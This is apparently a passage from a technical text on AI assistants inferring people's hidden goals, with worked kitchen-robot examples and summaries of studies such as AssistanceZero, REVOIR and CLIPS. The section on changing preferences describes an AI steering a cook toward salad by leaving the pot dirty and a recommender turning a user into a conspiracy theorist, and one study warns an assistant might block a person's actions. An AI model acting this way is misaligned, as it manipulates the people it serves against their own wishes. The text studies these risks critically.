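The threshold depends on the payoffs. If the right action gains G, the wrong one loses L and asking a question loses c, acting is better than asking when p is above 1 − c/(G + L). If a wrong bowl loses only 0.5, the threshold falls to 0.87 and the robot can act after one onion. If a wrong guess would ruin the dinner and lose 20, the threshold rises to 0.99 and the robot should ask even after two onions.

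With the original numbers, asking is always better than doing nothing. If the cook is on the phone and can't answer, the robot should fetch a bowl when p is above two thirds and otherwise leave both bowls in the cupboard.

Waiting is worth more than 0 if the robot can use what it sees while it waits. After one onion, there is a 60 per cent chance that the cook will fetch another, and the soup bowl will then be worth 0.94. If the cook fetches something else, the robot can still ask and get 0.8. Waiting for one more action is therefore worth 0.6 × 0.94 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.88, which is better than asking now if the delay lowers the payoff by less than 0.08. *MindZero* (2026) describes the same tension in a simulated building task, where a helper that infers the goal late has little left to help with, but one that commits early to a wrong goal can lose a lot before it corrects the mistake.

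### The price of false confidence

These decisions depend on accurate probabilities. For example, a robot that assumes a β of 2 when the cooks' β is 0.5 gives soup a probability of 0.98 after one onion instead of 0.73. It fetches the soup bowl because it calculates an expected value of 0.94, but on average it gets 3 × 0.73 − 2 = 0.19, less than the 0.8 it would have got by asking.

Underconfidence does less harm. If the two values of β are swapped, the robot asks an unnecessary question and gets 0.8 instead of 0.94. This loss of 0.14 is smaller than the 0.61 lost to overconfidence in this example, so a builder who doesn't know β should guess low. That advice would change if questions carried a large penalty and mistakes were easy to undo.

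### Helping before the goal is clear

Some actions are useful whatever the cook wants. Both dishes need a knife, so the robot can fetch one without knowing which dish the cook is making. A robot that waits to help until it has confidently predicted the goal misses these opportunities.

Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, compared ways for a robot to help when it is unsure of a person's goal. People used a joystick to steer a robot arm with a fork towards a bite of food on a plate. A predict-then-act method helped for only 31 per cent of the time on average, and took 29.4 seconds to become confident enough to start. Their own method averaged over the possible goals, so it could turn the fork the right way and move it towards all the bites at once. With this method, people finished faster and used the joystick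 less, and they preferred it for feeding. In a simpler grasping task they were also faster with it, but had no clear preference.

In another experiment, people wrapped boxes while a robot stamped others. They spent less time idle or colliding with the robot when it averaged over their possible goals than when it settled on one. Results for total time were mixed, because a robot that has settled on one goal can use a better motion planner.

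### Planning with a hidden reward

The choice between helping, waiting and asking is a small case of a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), a Markov decision process in which the agent can't see part of the state. For the robot, the hidden part is the cook's reward function. Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, call this kind of problem a hidden-goal MDP. If b is the robot's current posterior, the value of the best plan is:

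V(b) = maxₐ { R(b, a) + γ Σₒ P(o | b, a) × V(bₒ) }

R(b, a) is the immediate reward of action a, averaged over the candidate preferences. Each o is something the robot might observe next, such as an onion in the cook's hand or an answer to a question, and bₒ is the posterior after observing it. The formula leaves out the state of the kitchen to save space. Asking a question has a negative immediate reward, so all of its benefit comes from the last term, which reflects the better decisions the robot can make afterwards.

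Solving this exactly is rarely practical. With three possible moves for the cook and four for the robot at each step, there are about 62 billion sequences of ten steps, and each could leave the robot with a different posterior. Fern and colleagues proved that choosing the best action is PSPACE-complete even when the result of every action is certain, so no known algorithm efficiently solves all large problems of this kind.

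A common shortcut, called QMDP, plans as if all uncertainty will vanish after one step:

Q(b, a) ≈ Σ b(θ) × Q(a; θ)

Here b(θ) is the probability of preferences θ, and Q(a; θ) is the value of taking action a now and then acting with full knowledge of θ. The robot only has to solve one ordinary planning problem for each candidate θ.

The shortcut undervalues asking because it assumes that the robot will learn the dish at the next step without asking. Suppose γ is 0.95 and the robot has seen one onion. Waiting gets a value of 0.95, because the robot expects to fetch the right bowl at the next step. Asking gets 0.95 − 0.2 = 0.75, and fetching the soup bowl now gets 0.64, so the robot waits. If the cook then reads a recipe for ten minutes, the robot repeats the same calculation and keeps waiting. *Hindsight is Only 50/50* (2018) makes the general point that planners of this kind assign no value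 to gaining information.

Javdani and colleagues used the shortcut anyway. In their earlier paper, *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (2015), they explain that someone using a joystick constantly supplies new evidence and would probably find questions frustrating. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac use a two-player version of the shortcut's assumption, which is exact in games where the person's next action can identify the goal.

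Averaging over goals has advantages over picking one. In examples from *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024), a QMDP assistant, which averages over goals, kept both likely goals reachable, while an assistant that drew a goal at random from the posterior could make the other impossible. When the posterior was wrong, however, the QMDP assistant failed, and the random one sometimes helped by chance.

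### Which questions are worth asking

A question that removes a lot of uncertainty can still be useless. Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.4 to onion soup, 0.4 to leek soup and 0.2 to salad. Both soups use the same bowl, so fetching it now has an expected value of 3 × 0.8 − 2 = 0.4.

| Question | Information gained, in bits | Value after paying for the question |
|---|---|---|
| "Is it onion soup?" | 0.97 | 0.2 |
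| "Is it a soup?" | 0.72 | 0.8 |

The first question gives more information but leaves the robot worse off than acting at once. If the answer is yes, the robot fetches the soup bowl, as it would have done without asking. If the answer is no, the probability of soup falls to two thirds, and fetching the soup bowl has the same expected value as doing nothing. Neither answer improves the robot's choice, so asking lowers its expected value by 0.2.

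*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) builds this distinction into an assistant called REVOIR, which uses a language model to propose and weight a few guesses about what the user wants. For each possible question, REVOIR simulates the user's answer, updates the guesses and estimates how well it could then act. It asks the best question only if the estimated value of doing so, minus a penalty for asking, is higher than that of acting immediately.

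REVOIR was tested on simulated cooking tasks, such as making an omelette for a user with unstated preferences about non-dairy milk or the order of serving. When given examples of users' preferences, it satisfied 59 per cent of preferences for users who appeared in those examples and 56 per cent for new users. An earlier team's model, trained specifically to ask questions, satisfied 44 per cent and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. REVOIR also scored about six percentage points higher than an assistant that always asked.

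The best policy changes if the user can correct the assistant afterwards. Suppose a cook who gets the wrong bowl says so and the robot swaps it, which together reduce the payoff from 1 to 0.7. At even odds, fetching a bowl is then worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85, so the robot should guess instead of asking. In a separate test with ambiguous factual questions, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let users correct wrong answers. With the small model they used for this comparison, REVOIR was the only method that then needed fewer questions and corrections in total.

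General reasoning models did not make this trade-off well. GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions above low reasoning effort, and appeared to use the extra effort to compose an answer based on its first interpretation of the request.

REVOIR looks only one question ahead, so it can miss a pair of questions that are useful together but not separately. In the cooking tasks, it also had to ask all its questions before starting work, but a kitchen robot may do better to begin with the knife and ask later. All the users were simulated, although the assistant's user model differed from the one that produced the answers.

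### AssistanceZero

Some goals have too many details for an assistant to guess as a whole. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help people build houses in a simplified version of Minecraft. The building space is 11 × 10 × 10 blocks, with ten block types including air. The person can see a plan of the house, but the assistant can't. Both players gain 1 point each time either of them places or breaks a block correctly, and lose 1 each time either does so incorrectly. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier studies of assistance games.

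The assistant can be useful without knowing the whole plan. For example, once the person has outlined the house, the assistant can dig the foundations. Decorations require much more specific knowledge. The assistant can't ask about them, so at every step it has to decide whether to build something or wait for more evidence.

#### Why standard reinforcement learning failed

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm that learns from the rewards that follow its actions. PPO could easily build a house when it knew the plan, but it built nothing useful as an assistant.

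They think the feedback was too noisy. The shared reward depended partly on what the person did, and the assistant could lose a point even when its guess about the plan was sensible. Early in training, most of the assistant's blocks were wrong, so the easiest thing to learn was to stop building. PPO had to use this one signal to learn both to predict the house and to act on its predictions.

Several changes helped a little, including an extra training signal for placing the right type of block and giving the assistant points only for its own blocks. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that the second change could be dangerous, because the assistant may gain by stopping the person from placing blocks.

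#### Separating prediction from action

AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level. AlphaZero uses a neural network to suggest moves and evaluate positions, then improves on the suggestions by searching through possible continuations. The search requires the result of each move and a measure of how good that result is. An assistant has neither, because both depend on its human partner's hidden plan.

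AssistanceZero's network therefore has four outputs:

- which actions the assistant should consider
- how much reward to expect from here on
- how probable each block type is at each location in the finished house
- what the person is likely to do next

The search tries an action for the assistant, samples a response from the predicted human actions, and estimates the reward by averaging over the predicted houses. For example, if a location has a 0.7 probability of being stone, placing stone there is worth about 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The network then updates its predictions from the simulated response. Unlike QMDP, the search doesn't assume that the plan will become known at the next step.

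During training, the network learns its predictions directly from the true plans and the person's recorded actions, which are much clearer signals than the score. Laidlaw and colleagues also penalised sudden changes in its predictions of the house, because the network tended to overfit to the houses it had seen most recently.

They tested the assistants on 1,000 games with a simulated person, using houses that had not appeared in training.

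| Assistant | House completed | Blocks the person placed or broke | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 200 | – |
| PPO, standard | 72% | 203 | 0% |
| PPO, best version | 74% | 191 | 7% |
| AssistanceZero | 80% | 158 | 27% |

AssistanceZero did just as well with search turned off after training, so its advantage didn't come from extra computation during the game. But a version whose network couldn't remember earlier steps gave no help, presumably because much of the evidence about the person's plan lies in the order and timing of their actions.

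#### Choosing the simulated person

The assistant needs a human model to train with, and Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight. Two learned to build houses by maximising reward, with no data from people. Three used behaviour cloning on 18 recorded games by five people, who played half of the games alone and half with an experienced player helping. The other three used a method called piKL, which combined each clone with a search for actions that earn more reward.

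In the table below, prediction error measures how improbable each model found the actions of real people, so lower is better.

| Human model | Prediction error, person alone | Prediction error, person with a helper | House completed alone after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 12.24 | 99% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 6.52 | 100% |
| Clone of people alone | 2.11 | 2.15 | 30% |
| Clone of people with a helper | 2.13 | 2.06 | 40% |
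| Clone of both | 1.89 | 1.99 | 41% |
| piKL, people alone | 2.18 | 2.37 | 66% |
| piKL, people with a helper | 2.25 | 2.29 | 74% |
| piKL, both | 1.98 | 2.20 | 75% |
| Real people | – | – | 80% |

The reward-maximising models built much faster than people and predicted their actions poorly. The clones predicted individual actions best but built too slowly, probably because their small errors accumulated. The piKL models predicted almost as well and built at close to human speed.

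Laidlaw and colleagues then trained an assistant with each model and tested each assistant with all eight models. The piKL models produced the best assistants overall, and the reward-maximising models the worst. This supports the earlier advice to model a cook's habits as well as preferences. It also shows that the model that predicts most accurately isn't necessarily the best one to train with.

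#### Tests against imitation, and with people

Most AI assistants start by imitating people, so Laidlaw and colleagues built two that did the same. The first learned from 10,000 simulated games to predict, without seeing the plan, what a builder would do next, much as a code-completion tool predicts the next line. They made the second by fine-tuning the first on the recordings of the experienced helper.

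When the combined piKL model stood in for the person, these two assistants built 2 and 3 per cent of the house and saved the person about five actions out of 245. AssistanceZero built 26 per cent and saved about 65. But the fine-tuned assistant learned from only nine games of expert help, while AssistanceZero practised for millions of steps in simulation, so the comparison doesn't show how well imitation would work with more examples. The researchers didn't test reinforcement learning from human feedback, which they considered hard to apply to a game where single moves are difficult to judge.

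Sixteen people then each built one house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert, in varying order. They were told nothing about their helper.

| Helper | Average helpfulness, out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned imitation | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 |
| Human expert | 4.0 |

People also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. In one case, it built the walls too high, and after the person broke one of the extra blocks, it broke the rest. A kitchen robot with the same ability would put back the rest of the leeks after the cook put back one.

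The study was small, but it is good evidence that an assistant can act usefully when there are far more possible goals than anyone could list. The game made the problem easier than most real work in one respect, because every house has an exact plan. The researchers could therefore score each block and train the network on the right answer, which they couldn't do for a task like cooking dinner, where nobody has an exact record of what the cook wanted.

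### Policies that take the posterior as input

A robot with a short list of goals can use a simpler network. *Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Collaboration via Probabilistic Intent Inference* (Lin, Ghoreishi and colleagues, 2025) first computes a posterior over which subtask the person is heading for. It then trains a network to choose an action based on this posterior, both partners' positions and a list of finished subtasks. The training covers many possible posteriors, so the network learns what to do when the person's intention is clear and when it isn't.

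In a maze with nine subtasks, this policy averaged 775 points with a simulated partner. Acting on the single most probable subtask earned 763, and a weighted average similar to QMDP earned 765. The new policy still led by a few per cent or less when movements became less predictable.

Most of this improvement seems to come from better long-term planning rather than from handling uncertainty well. When Lin and colleagues withheld all information about the partner's intention, their policy still earned 773 points, more than the 769 that the other methods earned when given the true intention. Knowing the partner's intention raised the policy's score by only about three points, perhaps because either partner could do any of the subtasks.

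### When the cook's preferences change

If people can change their minds, a robot should become less confident in its estimate as time passes without new evidence. If the robot again assumes a 5 per cent chance of a change of dish before each action, the probability of soup falls from 0.98 after two onions to 0.89 after two more actions that give no evidence about the dish. That is below the 0.93 threshold, so the robot should ask before fetching the bowl.

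*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first efficient learning algorithms with a performance guarantee for repeated assistance games in which the person's preferences can change every round. Over enough rounds, the pair's average reward will approach or exceed 63 per cent (1 − 1/e) of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher share unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists think is false.

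The guarantee requires that the person also follow a learning algorithm and that the sequence of preferences be fixed before the game begins. A kitchen may not meet these conditions. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove fundamental limits on what an assistant can learn if the preferences may depend on earlier rounds, as they do when the assistant changes what the person wants.

### When the robot changes what the cook wants

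Suppose the cook prefers soup, and the robot's help makes each soup dinner worth 6. The robot is better at salads, so each salad dinner would be worth 10 to a cook who preferred salad. The robot can push the cook into making salads by leaving the soup pot dirty. Each salad dinner is worth only 2 for the first three evenings, but then the cook comes to prefer salad.

Over five evenings, helping with soup gives the cook a total satisfaction of 30, while pushing salad gives 3 × 2 + 2 × 10 = 26. Over ten evenings, the totals are 60 for soup and 76 for salad. A robot that maximizes the cook's total satisfaction over ten evenings will therefore leave the pot dirty to push salad, even if it has inferred the cook's preferences perfectly at every step.

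*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this problem with a Markov decision process in which the AI's actions can change the person's reward function. In the main example, Bob doesn't want a recommendation system to show him conspiracy theories, and his reward for the first one is −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and his reward for each further one is then +100. A system that maximises his total reward, scoring each step by his preferences at the time, will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

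They prove a more general version for cases where an AI can permanently switch a person from one reward function to another. If the best average satisfaction after the switch is higher than the best available without it, an AI that maximises satisfaction over a long enough period will always make the switch.

Planning over a shorter period removes this incentive but can create others. A robot that plans only for tonight's dinner has no reason to leave the pot dirty, but it may add too much salt because the cook will enjoy it now and regret it later. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets a click but makes people trust later recommendations less, so only a system that plans further ahead will avoid it.

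#### Whose preferences should count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to score an AI when preferences can change, and find a serious problem with each.

| What the AI maximises | Main problem |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction at each moment, by the person's preferences at that moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Satisfaction by the person's final preferences | Ignores any objection the person had at the start |
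| Satisfaction by the person's initial preferences | Can stop people from changing their minds |
| Satisfaction by the preferences the person would have developed without the AI | Can't help people to develop better ones, and may still influence them |
| Satisfaction at each moment, with no influence on preferences allowed | May leave the AI almost nothing to do |
| Satisfaction at the next step only | Allows influence that pays off at once, and limits what the AI can do |
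| Satisfaction by one set of preferences chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| Only what every possible set of preferences rates at least as highly as inaction | Often permits only inaction |

If the robot relied on the cook's initial preferences, it would value salads at 2 throughout and keep the pot clean. This seems the safest choice for the kitchen, but if the cook later tired of soup for unrelated reasons, the robot would keep steering them back to it.

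Serving a person's initial preferences can even give an AI a reason to change that person. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a character named Derek most wants to be a poet but would dislike the life once he had it. An AI that serves his initial ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he becomes.

#### Limits on influence

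Carroll and colleagues define an AI's influence as the difference between how a person's preferences develop with the AI and how they would have developed if it had done nothing. The strictest limit they consider allows no influence. In most of their examples, the AI can meet this limit only by doing nothing. The limit would also rule out tutoring and therapy, which people often seek because they want to change.

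Their own proposal, the last in the table, allows influence if it is *unambiguously desirable*. For every set of preferences θ that the person could come to have, the AI's strategy π must satisfy:

expected reward of π, judged by θ ≥ expected reward of doing nothing, judged by θ

The AI then chooses a passing strategy that no other passing strategy improves on for some θ without being worse for another. Leaving the pot dirty fails because, by the cook's original preferences, it is worse than having no robot. Sharpening the knives passes because it helps with both soup and salad. Getting out a soup bowl for a cook who is already making soup would usually pass too, because it makes nothing worse even by a salad lover's preferences.

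In Bob's case, the only strategy that passes the test is to do nothing. Carroll and colleagues suggest that such a result should make designers ask whether to build the system at all. Applying the test also requires knowing which preferences a person could develop, how the AI's actions would change them, and what would have happened without the AI. A builder of kitchen robots is unlikely to know all this, but can still forbid the most obvious ways to steer a cook, such as hiding ingredients or leaving pots dirty.

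## Using what people say as well as what they do

So far the robot has mostly watched the cook and occasionally asked a question. But most AI partners in 2026 are agents built on language models, and people constantly give them instructions, answer their questions and correct their mistakes. Like an action, a remark is evidence about what someone wants, and it can be just as ambiguous.

### How a remark enters the update

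To learn from a remark, the robot estimates how likely a person with each candidate preference would be to make it at that moment. It then multiplies this probability in with the others:

P(preference | action, words) ∝ P(action | preference) × P(words | preference) × P(preference)

Suppose a soup pot and a salad bowl are next to the robot, and the cook says "pass me that". The cook means the pot if making soup and the bowl if making salad. If the chance of the cook saying this now is one in ten for either dish, the words don't change the probability of soup. The robot learns from them that the cook needs something now, and it can use the cook's earlier actions to infer what. After the cook has fetched a knife and one onion, the probability of soup, and so of "that" meaning the pot, is 0.88. With the same payoffs as for the bowls, the robot should still ask, because acting was better than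 asking only above 0.93. If the cook fetches a second onion before speaking, the probability is 0.98, and the robot should pass the pot.

The same words would be evidence about the dish if the pot were the only thing near the robot. A salad cook would have little reason to say "pass me that" and might do so one time in a hundred. The words would then multiply the odds of soup by 10, slightly more than an onion does.

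Corrections work the same way. If the robot passes the pot after one onion, the cook might say "no, not that one". A salad cook would say this nine times in ten, and a soup cook might say it one time in twenty, because they wanted a smaller pot. The correction lowers the probability of soup from 0.88 to 0.29. A robot that took it as proof of salad would bring the bowl and be wrong again nearly three times in ten.

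Words and actions can also provide the same evidence. If the cook says "I'll get an onion" and then gets one, the robot learns almost nothing more about the dish from the trip, because a cook making salad who had said the same thing would also have gone. The robot avoids counting this evidence twice if it treats the words and the trip as results of a single plan.

### Instructions that leave things out

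People shorten their instructions because they expect the listener to fill in the rest. Someone who has put three plates on a table and asks for "the forks and knives" wants three of each. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* describes a system, CLIPS, that fills in these gaps by inferring the person's goal from both their instructions and their actions.

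CLIPS assumes that the person has a plan for both partners and mentions only part of it. For each candidate goal, it estimates the probability of an instruction in three steps:

1. Plan what the person and the assistant would each do to reach the goal.
2. Pick out the coming actions that are worth mentioning, and list the short commands that someone could make from them.
3. Use a language model to estimate how likely a person would be to express each command in the words the assistant heard.

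The probability of the words is the sum over all the commands:

P(words | plan) = Σ P(command | plan) × P(words | command)

In the kitchen, a soup plan might leave the robot two jobs, passing the pot and fetching the stock. The cook could ask for either job or both. If these three requests are equally likely, and a cook who wants only the pot says "pass me that" three times in ten, the pot request contributes ⅓ × 0.3 = 0.1 to the probability of hearing those words under the soup plan. The other two requests add almost nothing, because cooks would rarely use those words for them.

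CLIPS assumes the person is equally likely to speak under every plan, so silence doesn't affect its estimate of the plan. Someone building a kitchen assistant might want to change this, because a cook who is making a salad and can't find the lettuce would probably ask about it.

The system also leaves the assistant's own actions out of the evidence. Otherwise, an assistant that had stood still could treat this as part of the person's plan, conclude that the person's goal needed no help, and keep standing still.

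The researchers tested CLIPS on 30 puzzles in which a person wants one of four gems behind locked doors, and on 25 household problems such as laying a table. The table compares CLIPS with versions of it that used only the instructions or only the actions, and with an assistant that followed instructions literally. Plan length is relative to CLIPS, so 1.26 means reaching the goal took 26 per cent more steps than with CLIPS.

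| Method | Gem puzzles: probability given to the true goal | Gem puzzles: plan length | Household: probability given to the true goal | Household: plan length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Instructions only | 0.55 | 1.26 | 0.37 | 1.33 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 1.68 | 0.25 | 1.30 |
| Literal reading | – | 1.55 | – | 1.48 |

One hundred people also judged the gem puzzles. They gave the true goal an average probability of 0.67, and their judgements correlated with those of CLIPS at 0.93. In one puzzle, the person asks for one red key but needs two to reach the gem. CLIPS fetched both, while the literal assistant fetched only one. In another, the person asks the assistant to unlock a red door, but there are two red doors. CLIPS chose the one that led to both likely gems.

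These problems suited CLIPS because the researchers wrote them to be ambiguous and the simulated person followed the kind of joint plan that CLIPS assumes. The researchers also allowed only one instruction in each gem puzzle, because a second would have revealed the goal. If the cook gave more instructions, a system that used only the instructions would probably perform much closer to CLIPS.

### Using a language model to propose candidates

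CLIPS checks every possible goal, which is practical for four gems but not for everything a cook might make. Its researchers suggest using language models to propose likely goals instead. REVOIR, an assistant that asks questions, already uses a language model to propose guesses about what a user wants. *Observe, Share, or Predict?* (Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues, 2026) mentions another example, Hypothetical Minds, in which a language model writes and revises hypotheses about other agents' strategies.

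A language model helps when the cook wants an omelette but the robot's list has only soup and salad. Given the eggs and butter, it can easily add omelette, pancakes and cake. It may still miss an unusual dish, so "something else" should stay on the list.

The robot must also make sure that its prior doesn't already include the evidence it is about to count. Suppose omelette has a prior of 0.1, and a person is six times as likely to fetch eggs for an omelette as for any of the other dishes. Seeing the person fetch eggs should raise the probability of omelette to 0.4. If a language model that has been told about the eggs gives a probability of 0.4, and the robot uses that as its prior, counting the eggs again raises the probability to 0.8. A simple safeguard is to tell the model about the eggs when it lists the dishes, but not when it estimates how common each dish is.

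### Using a language model to score candidates

A robot can ask a language model how likely the cook's action is under each candidate, instead of planning a whole meal for each one. Gelpí and colleagues did this for a simulated diner. Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues tried it with a real robot arm and real people in *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026).

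A person and a robot took turns placing nine coloured pieces to build a structure. Each had a picture of how it should look from their own side, and neither could see the other's picture. The robot considered four pictures the person might have and started with a probability of 0.25 for each. After every two turns, a language model listed the actions a person with each picture might take, then compared the lists with what the person had done. The robot used the results as likelihoods in Bayes' rule. It could also talk with the person. An ordinary program checked that every piece the robot planned to place would fit and be supported.

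Five graduate students each worked with this robot, with the same robot without goal inference, and with a policy trained by reinforcement learning in self-play. Their average trust score beforehand was 68.6.

| Robot | Average steps | People who finished | Trust score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with goal inference | 5.2 | 5 of 5 | 84.9 |
| Language model without goal inference | 6.4 | 5 of 5 | 81.1 |
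| Reinforcement learning | 10.2 | 1 of 5 | 57.1 |

The probability of the correct picture rose after each update, so the inference seems to have worked. But with five people, a difference of 1.2 steps is weak evidence that the inference helped the team.

The failure of the reinforcement learning policy is clearer. Four people gave up on it in frustration. In simulation, two such policies paired together finished every time in five steps, but one paired with a language-model planner never finished within the 15-step limit. This is a common weakness of policies trained through self-play. Two language-model planners finished only 60 per cent of the time, so people probably contributed some of the good planning in the main experiment.

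Likelihoods from a language model may also be too extreme, which has the same effect as assuming too high a β. Mangalindan and colleagues leave to future work both calibrating these estimates and asking for clarification when confidence is low.

### Using a language model to answer directly

The simplest approach is to show a language model what the person has done and ask it what the person would want next. This doesn't ensure that the model weighs the evidence properly. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested whether training could teach a model to do so.

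In their task, an assistant recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user chose, repeating this for five rounds with the same user. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. There are 624 possible sets of preferences, few enough for a program called the Bayesian Assistant to compute the exact posterior after every choice.

Qiu and colleagues trained some models to give the correct answer, which was the flight the user went on to choose, and others to copy the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations, including its mistakes. The table shows the results for Gemma 2, an open model with nine billion parameters. Random guessing would be right 33 per cent of the time.

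| Assistant | Correct after one round | Correct after five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, no extra training | 37% | 37% |
| Gemma 2, trained on correct answers | 50% | 61% |
| Gemma 2, trained on the Bayesian Assistant's guesses | 57% | 76% |
| Bayesian Assistant | 58% | 81% |

Educated guesses taught the model more than correct answers did. One likely reason is that nobody could work out the correct answer from the evidence in the early rounds. Training on correct answers therefore teaches a model to be confident about things it has no way to know, while training on the guesses teaches it how much it can infer from the evidence.

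The training carried over to tasks the model had not practised. The Gemma model trained on guesses about flights was right 66 per cent of the time with hotels, up from 37 per cent, and 73 per cent of the time with real products in a simulated web shop, up from 54 per cent. A Bayesian program for the web shop would have been hard to write because users can care about almost anything a product description mentions.

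With 500 real people, the untrained models did well from the start but didn't improve. Most people want cheap flights, so a guess about the average person is often right. The trained models improved from round to round and outperformed the Bayesian Assistant, which did less well with people whose choices didn't match their stated preferences.

Qiu and colleagues also combined the two approaches by asking the model to rate the user's preferences on a scale of 1 to 5, then calculating the best flight from the ratings. This was generally more accurate than asking the model for a flight, and it lets a builder check the ratings. A kitchen robot's language model could likewise rate how much the cook cares about speed, warmth and freshness, and ordinary code could do the arithmetic.

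A model could learn to copy the recommendations without estimating anyone's preferences. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* by fitting simple linear readouts to the internal activity of the same Gemma models. They recovered estimates of the user's preferences from the middle layers, and these were closer to the Bayesian Assistant's posterior in the model trained on guesses than in the one trained on correct answers. When the researchers altered this activity to insert a particular belief about the user, the model trained on guesses changed its recommendations somewhat. Moving that model's beliefs into the one trained on correct answers made the second model agree more with the Bayesian Assistant, though still less than the model trained on guesses did.

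The training seems to have produced something like an estimate of preferences that the model partly relies on. The evidence is incomplete because no single layer accounted for the whole effect, and how accurately the researchers could read a model's beliefs didn't predict how closely its choices followed the Bayesian Assistant's.

### What current models infer from weeks of behaviour

The Gemma experiments show what training can change, but those models are far weaker than the ones people now use. *JARVIS-Bench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 54 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on records of real people's lives. Forty-two people logged their meals, work, shopping and leisure for 28 to 44 days, and answered 100 multiple-choice questions about preferences not stated in the logs. The models had to predict their answers. Each question had four options, so guessing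 would be right 25 per cent of the time.

| What the model received | Average accuracy over 54 models | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 34.8% | – |
| The full log | 47.2% | 55.0% |
| The log, a personal profile and a vague summary of the person's survey answers | – | 73.2% (GPT-6 Astra) |

Adding only the profile to the log raised the average by just 3.5 points, so the models learned more from what people did than from how they described themselves. But even the best model got almost half the questions wrong when it had to rely on the log.

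Real use may be harder still, because a language model wrote roughly half the events in the logs to fill gaps, and planted clues to the person's preferences in them. Four representative models given the full log lost 2 to 11 points of accuracy when the researchers removed these events. However, people might not answer all 100 questions the same way twice, so probably no method could get a perfect score.

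An agent also has to act on what it infers. *AdaptArena* (2026) tested an agent that inferred users' preferences from their past behaviour on websites and then carried out new tasks for them. It performed less than half as well as an agent given the true preferences. Even when an inference was correct, the agent didn't always complete the task.

When watching is this unreliable, questions become more valuable, especially if the answers stay useful. Suppose knowing whether the cook likes garlic adds 0.05 to the value of each dinner, and asking subtracts 0.2 once. Asking isn't worthwhile for one dinner, but over ten dinners the answer adds 0.5. *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow* (2026) builds a test around this idea, in which web agents can ask about 27 hidden attributes of a simulated user and earn credit for how well they handle the user's later tasks.

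A user's answers can also go out of date, so *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) follows each simulated user through 99 sessions over four months and changes five of the user's preferences. An agent needs to ask again often enough to avoid relying on outdated preferences, but not so often that it becomes a nuisance.

### When predicting a partner does harm

Szlatincsán and colleagues tested whether a language-model agent is a better partner when it predicts what the other will do before it acts. In 1,000 simulated household tasks, a robot and a simulated human, both run by the same language model, worked together without discussing their plans. The researchers varied whether each could see what the other was doing, whether they shared what they knew about where objects were, and whether they had to predict each other's next action. They tried each combination with four models.

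Agents succeeded less often when they had to predict in 15 of 16 comparisons, by between 2 and 7 percentage points. For DeepSeek V3.2, with no other information about the partner, success fell from 82 to 75 per cent. The researchers think the agents committed too early. An agent that expects its partner to do a job may leave it undone.

Seeing what the partner was doing helped more, cutting DeepSeek's unnecessary work from 38 to 28 per cent of its actions. Sharing the locations of objects shortened DeepSeek's tasks by 23 per cent, mainly because the agents spent less time searching.

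The predictions were also less accurate than they seemed, because many were counted as correct when the agent had named what its partner was already doing. When only the next action counted, accuracy on the type of action fell by more than a third on average.

The study provides little evidence about inferring preferences because none of the four models was among the strongest available, the human was simulated, and both agents already knew the task. It does suggest that a kitchen robot should check what the cook is doing before acting on a prediction, and shouldn't drop a job just because it expects the cook to do it.

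### Asking people to compare plans

A cook who can't say exactly how much they like chopping can often say which of two plans they prefer. The usual model of such choices, the Bradley–Terry model, is the Boltzmann rule with two options and β = 1, applied to the total reward of each plan. Suppose the cook chops in plan A and the robot chops in plan B. A cook who likes chopping gives A a reward of 4 and B a reward of 2, and a cook who dislikes it gives the reverse. The first cook picks A with probability 0.88 and the second with probability 0.12. If the cook picks A, the odds that they like chopping rise by a factor of 7.4, the same effect that one onion has on the odds of soup.

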